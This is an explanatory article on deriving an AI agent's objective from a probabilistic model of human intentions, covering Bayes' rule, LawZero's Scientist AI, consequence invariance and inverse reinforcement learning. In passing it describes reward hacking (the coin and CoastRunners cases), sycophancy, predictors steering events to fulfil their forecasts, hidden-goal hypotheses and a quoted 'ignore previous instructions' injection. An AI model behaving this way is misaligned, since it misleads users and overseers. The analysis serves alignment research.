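# Deriving an AI agent's objective from a probabilistic model of human intentions

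## What does it mean to infer an agent's objective instead of writing it?

Deriving an AI agent's objective from a probabilistic model of human intentions is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Developers usually give an agent its goal by writing down a score for it to maximise or by training it on people's approval of what it produces. Under this proposal, a model first uses what people say and do to estimate what they are trying to bring about, and assigns a probability to each possibility. A later agent then takes its goal from those probabilities. The idea is related to older work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and on assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows.

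An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and its *objective* is whatever those choices serve to achieve. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as depending on how much the system can do in the world, how strongly its behaviour tends towards goals, and how intelligent it is. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) writes it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to make the total large. Reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training agents, adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

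An agent can learn an objective that differs from its reward function. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned behavior that was merely correlated with it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* likens training a neural network to training an animal, and contrasts both with ordinary software, which follows a specification. So even a perfect account of what people intend would not by itself produce an agent that pursues those intentions, if the agent has to learn them through training.

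An agent needs beliefs as well as a goal. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and a drone with the harmless goal is still unsafe if its map puts the delivery address on a highway. Ordinarily, designers supply the goal and the beliefs come from data. An agent that infers its objective instead treats what the user wants as another fact about the world that it must find evidence for, like the size of a folder. Someone still has to write the rule that the agent should pursue what the user wants, and decide which behaviour counts as evidence of those wants.

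### Instruction, intention, preference and value

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent with access to the company's files to "free up space on the shared drive". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things we might align an AI system with, and four of them are enough to analyze this request.

The *instruction* is the words and nothing more. An agent that wiped the whole drive would have complied.

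The *intention* is the outcome the worker wants from the request, perhaps enough room for a video upload on Friday. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for intended outcomes in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their action if another action would be just as good for them, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends the payout, because he would not burn the garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

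The same test works on the office worker. If the company had just bought more storage, the worker would not bother to type the request, so the free space is an intended outcome. Suppose a colleague also loses the only copy of a contract. The worker would still want the space if the contract were going to vanish anyway, so its loss is a side effect. The agent cannot learn from the test whether the worker would accept that loss, which makes the request dangerous. A useful hypothesis about the worker's intention therefore has to include what the agent must leave alone.

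A *preference* is a ranking of options. Given a choice between compressing the old folders and deleting them, the worker may well prefer compression without having thought of it when typing. Behaviour, such as not opening those folders for three years, gives only weak evidence about preferences. Gabriel points out that people's behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices they actually face, which leaves out rare and important cases such as emergencies. Not opening the folders for three years doesn't show whether the worker would want them in a tax audit. People also choose badly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or revealing anything about what they value.

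A *value* is what the worker cares about for its own sake, such as not wrecking other people's work. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values from preferences, which depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and from goals, which are often strategies for pursuing a value. It also argues that vague definitions of value are hard to apply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences provide information about these and can serve as a proxy for them, but should not be the target of alignment.

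The same objection could be made to intentions, since they too come from something deeper. Gabriel observes that an intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful however clearly the person expresses it. A system also can't infer intentions while ignoring the other layers, because the implied meaning of a request depends on culture, institutions and what people in general care about. Intention does have the advantage of being narrower than value and closer to what the worker asked for. That makes it an adequate target when the request is to deal with a full disk, but not when it is to ruin a competitor.

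### Three ways to set the objective

The developer of the office agent could write a reward, say one point for every gigabyte it frees. An agent that maximises this score empties the drive. The same failure occurred in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Developers trained an agent to maximise its score, intending it to finish the race. Gabriel reports that it instead went in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing.

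The developer could patch the objective by subtracting points for deleting anything that someone opened in the past year, but the agent would then spare the active files and delete the signed contract that nobody has had reason to reopen. Bengio and colleagues argue that patching has no natural end, because a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They add that the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. This is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that follows the real goal under mild optimisation stops following it under strong optimisation.

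Training on human approval means the developer doesn't have to write the score. People compare outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that this rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator. They count sycophancy, language models' habit of telling users what they like to hear, among present-day examples of misalignment. In the office example, an evaluator sees a tidy message reporting 200 gigabytes freed and approves it. If the contract was also deleted, the evaluator does not know it yet, and a more candid message listing doubtful deletions might have scored lower.

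Inferring an objective would use much of the same evidence as training on approval, and the difference between them is easy to overstate. A system trained on approval learns to obtain the evaluator's click on "approve", while a system that infers the objective would try to explain the click. One possible explanation is that the evaluator did not look very closely.

The third way is to have a model assign weights to several accounts of what the worker meant, and to give the agent the weighted set or something computed from it. LawZero, the organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI that could supply the weights. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he aims to explore how to design safe agents on such a foundation. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues hope that a system that stays uncertain about human intentions, and acts conservatively because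 of that uncertainty, will not stray far from the real goal while it pursues an approximation. They credit earlier research with the general approach and say that it still needs advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning.

### Bayes' rule

"Weighing" has an exact meaning here. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence has been taken into account, and Bayes' rule gives it, for a hypothesis h and evidence e:

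P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The term P(e) is the total probability of the evidence, which is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one.

Suppose two hypotheses about the office worker's wishes are equally probable at the outset: the agent may delete old folders, or it must keep them. A worker who is happy to see folders go would phrase the request this way 40% of the time, against 10% for a worker who needs them kept. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "may delete" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "must keep". These add up to 0.25, so the posterior for "may delete" is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. At a law firm where only one such worker in five is happy to see old folders go, the same words and likelihoods give products of 0.08 and 0.08, and the posterior drops to 0.5.

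The likelihoods come from a *human model*, a small theory of how people talk when they want various things. For the prior, Bengio and colleagues use simplicity. The prior probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. That rule is sensible for theories of physics, but it helps little with the folders, because "delete them" and "keep them" are about equally short, and which is more likely depends on the habits of the office.

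The prior may express the agent's uncertainty or someone else's. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that earlier work commonly treats it as the agent's own belief, a distribution that the designer gives the agent. Such a prior is part of the algorithm being evaluated, so it makes little sense as the standard for judging the agent. For analysing catastrophes, the paper prefers a prior that represents the uncertainty of the designer or a third party. An agent that takes its objective from a posterior has its own prior built in, so any errors in that prior also affect its calculation that an action is probably fine.

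### The shared drive in numbers

This example holds the posterior fixed at the first of those results, which gives probability 0.8 to hypothesis D, that the agent may delete old folders, and 0.2 to hypothesis K, that it must keep them. The agent can delete the folders, compress them, or ask the worker first. The payoffs measure each outcome's value to the worker in arbitrary units.

| Action | Worth if D is true (0.8) | Worth if K is true (0.2) |
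|---|---|---|
| Delete old folders | +10 | −100 |
| Compress old folders | +4 | +4 |
| Ask first | best action under D, minus 1 | best action under K, minus 1 |

Deleting frees the most room, so it is better than compressing when D is true, but it destroys something the office needs when K is true. If the agent asks, it loses one unit for the interruption and then takes whichever action suits the answer.

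The crudest way to turn this posterior into behaviour is to pick the most probable hypothesis and act as though it were certain. D is four times as probable as K, and under D deletion is worth the most, so the agent deletes. The expected value of that choice, each payoff multiplied by its probability, is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8 − 20 = −12.

The agent's best guess about what the worker wants is the most probable one, and four times out of five nobody complains, but on average the agent still does harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary ways of training neural networks can lead them to commit to a single guess like this. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual training objectives don't penalize a network for putting all its belief in one of them, and the network then ignores any harm that the others predict.

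So the agent has to take the 0.2 into account when it decides what to do. The first question to settle about the proposal is whether uncertainty about what people want is enough to produce *deference*, meaning that the agent asks, waits or accepts correction when it could have acted on its own estimate. The second is what new errors the inference introduces. A written reward can be wrong, but a developer can at least read it. The 0.8 depends on a prior and on a theory of how office workers phrase their requests, and if either is wrong, the agent may delete the folders even though its uncertainty appears reasonable.

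## How could a non-agentic predictor represent what people intend?

In the shared-drive example, the 0.8 came from likelihoods that someone had to make up. LawZero wants Scientist AI to produce such numbers from evidence, for any statement a user asks about. Its core is a *predictor*, which outputs probabilities for statements and isn't trained to bring about outcomes. An agent's objective can be based on those probabilities only if the predictor represents what a person wants as something it can estimate and doesn't bias the estimate to suit a goal of its own.

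### Turning text into evidence

Developers train ordinary language models to continue text that people wrote. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if claims that the Earth is flat flooded the internet, models trained on that text would repeat them. Scientist AI would instead train on text rewritten through a process LawZero calls *contextualization*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. A million flat-Earth posts would then teach the predictor about the people who write them, without necessarily making a flat Earth more probable.

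The office worker's request is also a communication act. The record would read something like "At 10:14 on Tuesday the worker typed 'free up space on the shared drive'", which is true whatever the worker meant. Recording the request this way removes its force as a command. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a hostile input containing an instruction to ignore previous instructions, which would be recorded only as the fact that someone wrote those words. Honest instructions would be recorded the same way, so the predictor doesn't obey the worker either.

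A non-agentic predictor could represent intentions as *latent variables*, which nobody observes but which help explain what people did observe. For example, a company may claim that its drug works because the drug does work, or because the company wants to sell it. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the design in the 2026 theory paper by Bengio and colleagues requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also named the author's intentions as a possible cause of the text. They chose not to specify such causes in advance, and expect the system to learn them and their causal links to what people wrote.

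The design has a rule that makes the system consider whether a factual claim is true, but the rule doesn't cover requests, because a request asserts nothing. The system considers "the worker wants X" only if the *Explainer*, a second trained component that suggests latent statements relevant to a query, proposes it. The Explainer probably would, because it is hard to explain why someone types a request without mentioning what they want, but this depends on successful learning rather than a rule.

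Every statement also has to describe a determinate property of the world. "Yoshua prefers the color red" does this, unlike "Red is the best color." This requirement is easier to meet for intentions than for values, since people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that the worker wants the folders kept. But a worker who has never thought about the old folders may not want anything in particular done with them, so it is more careful to query whether the worker would object on learning that the agent had deleted them.

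### One query about the shared drive

The predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability of y given x. Let x be the record of the request and y be "the worker would object if the agent deleted the old folders". This statement is close to hypothesis K, that the agent must keep the folders, so suppose a single pass through the network gives 0.2.

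The system can also take longer over the question. The Explainer proposes latent statements that bear on it, Q judges how probable they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the Explainer proposes z, "the office is expecting a tax audit". Q gives z a probability of 0.1. It gives y a probability of 0.92 if an audit is coming and 0.12 if not. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

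Q(y | x) = 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.092 + 0.108 = 0.20.

Now add an email in which the accounts department says that the auditors are coming in March. Contextualization records this as something accounts wrote, because accounts could be mistaken. If such an email is 27 times as likely when an audit is coming as when it is not, the odds of an audit go from 1 to 9 against to 3 to 1 in favour, and the probability of z rises to 0.75. With the email in the context,

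Q(y | x, email) = 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69 + 0.03 = 0.72.

The probability that the worker would object has more than tripled, even though the worker has typed nothing new. An agent that looked only at the wording of the request would still estimate that probability at 0.20.

The form of the query also matters. "The worker will click yes if the agent asks to delete the folders" is a statement about a future communication act, and the predictor could easily give it a probability of 0.9 if the worker clicks yes to everything. Bengio and colleagues warn that the answers to such queries show only what a human would say. An agent that is supposed to serve the worker's intention needs the 0.72 probability of the intention itself, not the 0.9 probability of approval that training on approval targets.

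Nobody can check the 0.72 against the true intention. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. The calculation can still be right or wrong. Given a prior and a dataset, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior, so "the posterior probability of y is below 0.75" is a mathematical claim even though y is about someone's mind. The accuracy argument covers such claims. It assumes that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the queries people actually ask it. It follows that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.9, becomes rare.

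The result depends mostly on the assumption, and the proof from there takes only a few lines. The result also doesn't show that the posterior is accurate about this particular worker. If the data contain a lot about law firms and little about the worker's office, the predictor can match its posterior exactly and still be wrong about what the worker wants.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

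A predictor whose answers affect the world can become accurate by changing the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Similarly, in the office, the predictor could forecast that the worker won't mind the deletion, leading the agent to delete the folders and the worker to get used to it. If the developers then rewarded the predictor for accuracy, they would be rewarding it for changing the worker.

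Under LawZero's *consequence invariance* requirement, nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep may favour a predictor because of the actual or predicted consequences of people using its answers. Training only fits the predictor to a fixed dataset, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an outside intervention, so users can ask separately what would happen if the system released 0.8 or 0.3. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions of this kind and say that getting accurate answers to them remains an open problem.

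Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled counterpart, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction, so that the chance of moving up can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. To steer the number to +5, a predictor would forecast "up" whenever the number was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. But swapping up and down turns +5 into −5, and an invariant predictor must steer towards both equally strongly. It therefore can't bring the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. They add that the protection depends on how many such relabellings the query language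 can express, which they do not analyse.

They prove that the exact posterior is invariant in this sense. A half-trained network almost certainly isn't, since its errors will be lopsided. So they place the requirement on the training process, but concede that it is hard to verify from the system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

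Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this should keep goals out of the predictor. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The posterior at the end of training has no goals either, and no signal during training favours one outcome over another. This is a good argument that training doesn't push the predictor towards a goal, but it is less convincing about goals that arise by accident.

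Consequences can also enter the training data more slowly, because Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of a deployed predictor to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. If workers adapted to the first predictor's guesses about them, the next predictor would learn from records of that adaptation. No single run rewards this, but over several runs the guesses could still become partly self-fulfilling.

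### The 2026 safety theorem

The theorem in the 2026 paper addresses the accidents. Designers first specify a harmful event H. They put the predictor behind a *guardrail*, a check that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of H too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training, Bengio and colleagues prove, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

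C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band and C is 100, the bound is one in 10,000.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem is just algebra once one grants the limit C. The theorem matters only if the product is small, and neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that R is small because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent,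 the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure deserves little weight for intentions, because a predictor that underestimates how much people mind losing old files would make the same error in every office, so thousands of errors could have a single cause. By the appendix's own account, the rarity argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Whether they do is an empirical question.

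Several other assumptions accompany the theorem. The posterior has to be safe enough with the guardrail in place, and checking answers one at a time doesn't ensure this, since many small acceptable risks can add up. Another assumption is that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer events. The accuracy argument also assumes that the space of models contains a correct one. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no completed algorithm. This is a large gap, because everything the predictor learns about what people want passes through that step first.

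The theorem does not cover misuse or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it establish that the data reveal the relevant hazards. In the shared-drive example, suppose no record shows that the signed contract exists in only one copy. The posterior then assigns disaster a low probability, the agent deletes the contract, and the theorem still holds. It also holds if the worker wants the folders deleted to hide them from auditors. Office agents ordinarily do damage in these ways, so the theorem would be of limited help to someone deciding whether to trust an objective inferred from the worker's request.

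### Objections and replies

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that the predictor might get little training in judging facts, as opposed to reports of facts, because almost every record outside science and mathematics would be a communication act. They reply that the predictor must put a probability on the underlying claim every time someone makes one. They also expect it to prefer factual explanations, because one fact can account for what many people say, and they present this as a premise for experiments to check. The approach depends more on this premise for intentions than for chemistry, where measurements can anchor the factual statements. There is no measurement of what the worker wanted, and a variable labelled "wants" might not match what people mean by the word.

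Another objection is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021. A network may represent something internally that its answers don't reflect. For instance, it might represent that the worker will regret the deletion but answer according to what the worker would say. The reply is that the Explainer has to put its latent statements into words, and the probabilities of those statements are used to calculate the final number. A rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should then be inconsistent with the other probabilities and raise the training loss. The paper describes this as only a partial solution, since some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

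In 2016, Paul Christiano raised the possibility that some hypotheses in the posterior might explain the data and also carry hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that their simplicity prior gives such hypotheses less weight, and that planning in pursuit of hidden goals takes computing capacity the network needs for prediction. They also called for more research on the threat. Their reply seems weaker for a predictor of human behaviour than for one of planetary orbits. A theory of office workers already has to describe agents that plan and pursue goals, so a hypothesis with a hidden agenda may be able to reuse much of that description with little added complexity. The 2026 paper adds that if the evidence did point to a hidden malicious agent, an accurate posterior would predict that agent's harms too and the guardrail would withhold more answers, which helps as long as the network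 follows the posterior.

Useful systems run experiments, ask questions and adapt, so a predictor that does none of this might still lose out to agents. LawZero proposes to handle these actions in a *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor that uses criteria people can read and audit. The scaffold could ask the worker about the old folders and add the reply to the context of the next query. LawZero rules out training the predictor on how such conversations turn out. If developers trained a component to choose the questions, its objective would have to be better estimates, not a happier worker. These limits exclude a lot of feedback that agent developers now rely on.

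### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's *Research* page lists three papers, and the only one with experiments tests ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. They could identify it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it provides no evidence about inferring intentions.

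The list is incomplete because it omits LawZero's July 2026 theory paper, which does not report a trained Scientist AI either. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

A cheaper experiment would be to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. Bengio and colleagues say that this could provide evidence about how the approach compares on safety and accuracy. They would not start the real predictor from such a model because, according to the 2025 paper, a model that has learned to imitate people may have absorbed human-like agency along with their language. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case that a Scientist AI would estimate intentions well rests on argument.

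### Predicting an intention and adopting it

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed using a Scientist AI to help human scientists work out whether it is possible to design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. They wanted a non-agentic helper because an untrusted agent might propose code with back doors that nobody can detect. They left both questions open, but suggested a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, as a starting point for stronger guarantees. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

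The plan doesn't yet connect the predictor's estimates to an agent's goal, and the predictor won't do this by itself. LawZero's training is supposed to prevent sycophancy and scheming, but LawZero acknowledges that this does not make the predictor morally good. The predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle without being motivated to follow it. The 0.72 is as useful to a fraudster looking for requests that the worker will approve without scrutiny as it is to an agent whose goal is to leave the worker's files alone.

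LawZero counts this indifference as an advantage, because a predictor that cared about the worker would have a reason to distort its estimates. But the rule to pursue what the worker wants then has to go into the scaffold, and someone has to decide who may ask the predictor about whom. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring public users from asking about the behaviour of agents, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Asking what a named colleague wants is similar to asking how that colleague would behave, so an office agent would probably need access that the public doesn't have.

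The guardrail can also be less accurate than an objective would need to be. Bengio and colleagues write that defining the harmful event H well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but that H does not need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This reasoning does not extend to an objective computed from the predictor's estimates. Goodhart's law applies to such an objective, so some of the best-scoring actions would be ones where the predictor had overestimated how pleased the worker would be.

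## How far does human behaviour reveal the intention behind it?

So far the evidence about the office worker has been verbal, consisting of a typed request and an email from the accounts department. The worker's actions on the shared drive are also evidence. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses such behaviour to infer a reward function, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

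Copying what a person does is simpler than inferring what they want, but copying fails when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with a branch of economics that independently arrived at similar mathematics. It gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what buyers would do under a lower tax. Economists instead inferred what buyers want from their choices under the high tax, then calculated how they would choose under other rates. An office agent faces a similar problem because it can go through forty thousand folders in an afternoon, which the worker has never done.

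A reward inferred this way assigns a value to every situation the person could be in, so it is closer to a preference than to an intention. The difference hardly matters in the shared-drive example, because each hypothesis, D (the agent may delete old folders) and K (it must keep them), has its own payoffs.

### From one reward to many

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so a candidate reward has to make the observed action at least as good as every alternative in every situation. A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because all actions tie. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the candidates, and preferred the reward under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer, but people don't necessarily prefer their chosen actions by a wide margin.

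In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. In their example, an expert keeps moving through the same few states, and at least three kinds of reward explain this equally well, each placing the prize in a different state. To apply Bayes' rule they needed a human model, meaning the probability of each action given each reward. Theirs has become the usual choice:

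P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total value, under reward R, of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions a′. People who choose this way are called *Boltzmann-rational*. The number β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, is the assumed degree of rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best action more reliably. The model also assumes that people make a mistake less often the more value it loses them.

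Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's way of acting doesn't change over time, which would exclude a worker who became careful after losing a file last spring. They also show that if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to be near zero. The posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, so one reward represents it poorly. Acting on that reward alone would repeat the mistake of deleting the folders because D is more probable than K.

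In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, the Bayesian method came substantially closer than the original algorithm to the true reward, which the researchers had assigned to the demonstrators. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest real application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. Drivers choose routes constantly and errors do little harm, so learning their preferences is much easier than learning how someone feels about a contract that nobody has opened in three years.

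### What one compressed folder reveals

Suppose the agent finds a record of the worker compressing an old folder when deleting it would have been just as easy. Take the payoffs from the earlier table as the worker's own. Under D, deleting is worth 10 and compressing 4, so the probability of compressing is

exp(4β) / (exp(4β) + exp(10β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(6β)).

Under K, deleting is worth −100, and the same calculation gives 1 / (1 + exp(−104β)). The probability of D was 0.80 before the agent found the record.

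| Assumed β | Probability of compressing if D is true | Probability of compressing if K is true | Probability of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.354 | almost 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | almost 1 | 0.01 |

With β = 0.1, D gets 0.8 × 0.354 = 0.283 and K gets 0.2, so the probability of D is 0.283 / 0.483, or about 0.59. A worker that error-prone could easily have compressed the folder by mistake. With β = 1, a worker who was happy to delete would compress only once in about 400 choices, so the same record makes K almost certain.

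The evidence is the same in every row, so the inferred probability of D depends mostly on the assumption about rationality. That assumption also changes what the agent does. With the earlier payoffs, when D has probability 0.59, asking first is worth about 6.5, against 4 for compressing, so the agent asks. When D has probability 0.01, asking is worth about 3.1, and the agent compresses the folders without checking.

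The agent could also treat β as unknown. If it starts by giving β = 0.1 and β = 1 equal probability, updating on the record gives D a probability of 0.42 and raises the probability of β = 0.1 to 0.71, because a slip is one possible explanation for the behaviour. This represents the agent's uncertainty about β better than picking a row does, but the 0.42 depends on the equal split.

More observations would seem to be the remedy. If the worker had compressed ten folders in a row, D would fall to about 0.0001 even with β = 0.1. But that number comes from treating the ten choices as ten independent slips. A worker who wrongly believed that staff accounts cannot delete anything would also compress ten in a row. Suppose the agent gives this false belief a probability of 0.3 whichever hypothesis is true. Then the probability of ten compressions under D is at least 0.3, and D ends up at

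0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55.

People's mistakes often have a persistent cause. A model of human behaviour that allows only for random noise assigns a higher probability to the wrong intention each time such a mistake is repeated.

### Inferring the goals of people who plan badly

*Bayesian inverse planning* infers a person's goals from their observed actions, using a model of how the person plans. The model can include specific human failings. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about their values.

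Evans and colleagues included false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards, in their model. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop, and gives in. Beth expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given the route a person takes, the program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise.

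In one experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same character, who went to the donut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 participants (54%) agreed. This shows that many people don't simply count visits, but such a small majority could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that most people prefer the more sophisticated explanation. As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, the participants were also guessing, so agreement with them doesn't establish what someone like Alice really wants.

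Plans can also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out a partial plan and then plans again. Its algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each new action, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. In one maze, a character seeking a blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. The algorithm still identifies the blue gem as the goal, since someone with that goal and a short planning horizon would plausibly make that mistake.

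In what amounts to a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for a Bayesian IRL baseline. The baseline did badly partly because it treats backtracking as random noise in the character's actions, whereas a human observer sees a change of plan. In a separate test, five people produced the paths. Three quarters of the way along a path, the algorithm's top guess was right 79% of the time with three possible goals, and 73% with five.

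The list of possible goals was given in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates possible goals from the observed scene. When someone spelling words with blocks puts "i" on top of "n", for example, the program proposes "pink". The office agent's list may also omit the worker's actual goal, because the worker may want the folders moved to an archive, which neither D nor K covers.

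### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the human model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, several rewards may predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot distinguish between them. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how a reward can vary without changing each kind of evidence.

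A perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals only which actions are best. Under D, such a worker always deletes, whether deleting beats compressing by 6 units or by 600. Mistakes are more informative because their frequency depends on the size of the gap. A worker with β = 0.1 mistakenly compresses 35% of the time if the gap is 6 units and 12% of the time if it is 20.

This works only if β is already known, because β and the payoffs enter the formula as a product. Multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the behaviour unchanged, so someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly looks just like someone who cares a little and chooses carefully. This ambiguity will matter when an agent has to average over several hypotheses. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies how to infer both the players' rewards and their rationality in competitive games. Its method recovers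 a unique answer only if the scale of the reward is known beforehand, the players are not choosing uniformly at random, and the observed play gives enough independent information about the different features of the reward.

For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly two kinds of ambiguity remain. The first is *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

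γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to situations (zero at a final one) and γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. It amounts to a bonus on entering a situation that has to be paid back on leaving. The bonuses cancel along the way, so no action gains on any other. Behaviour therefore can't reveal whether the worker's satisfaction comes when the space is freed or on Friday when the video uploads. This is mostly harmless, since potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

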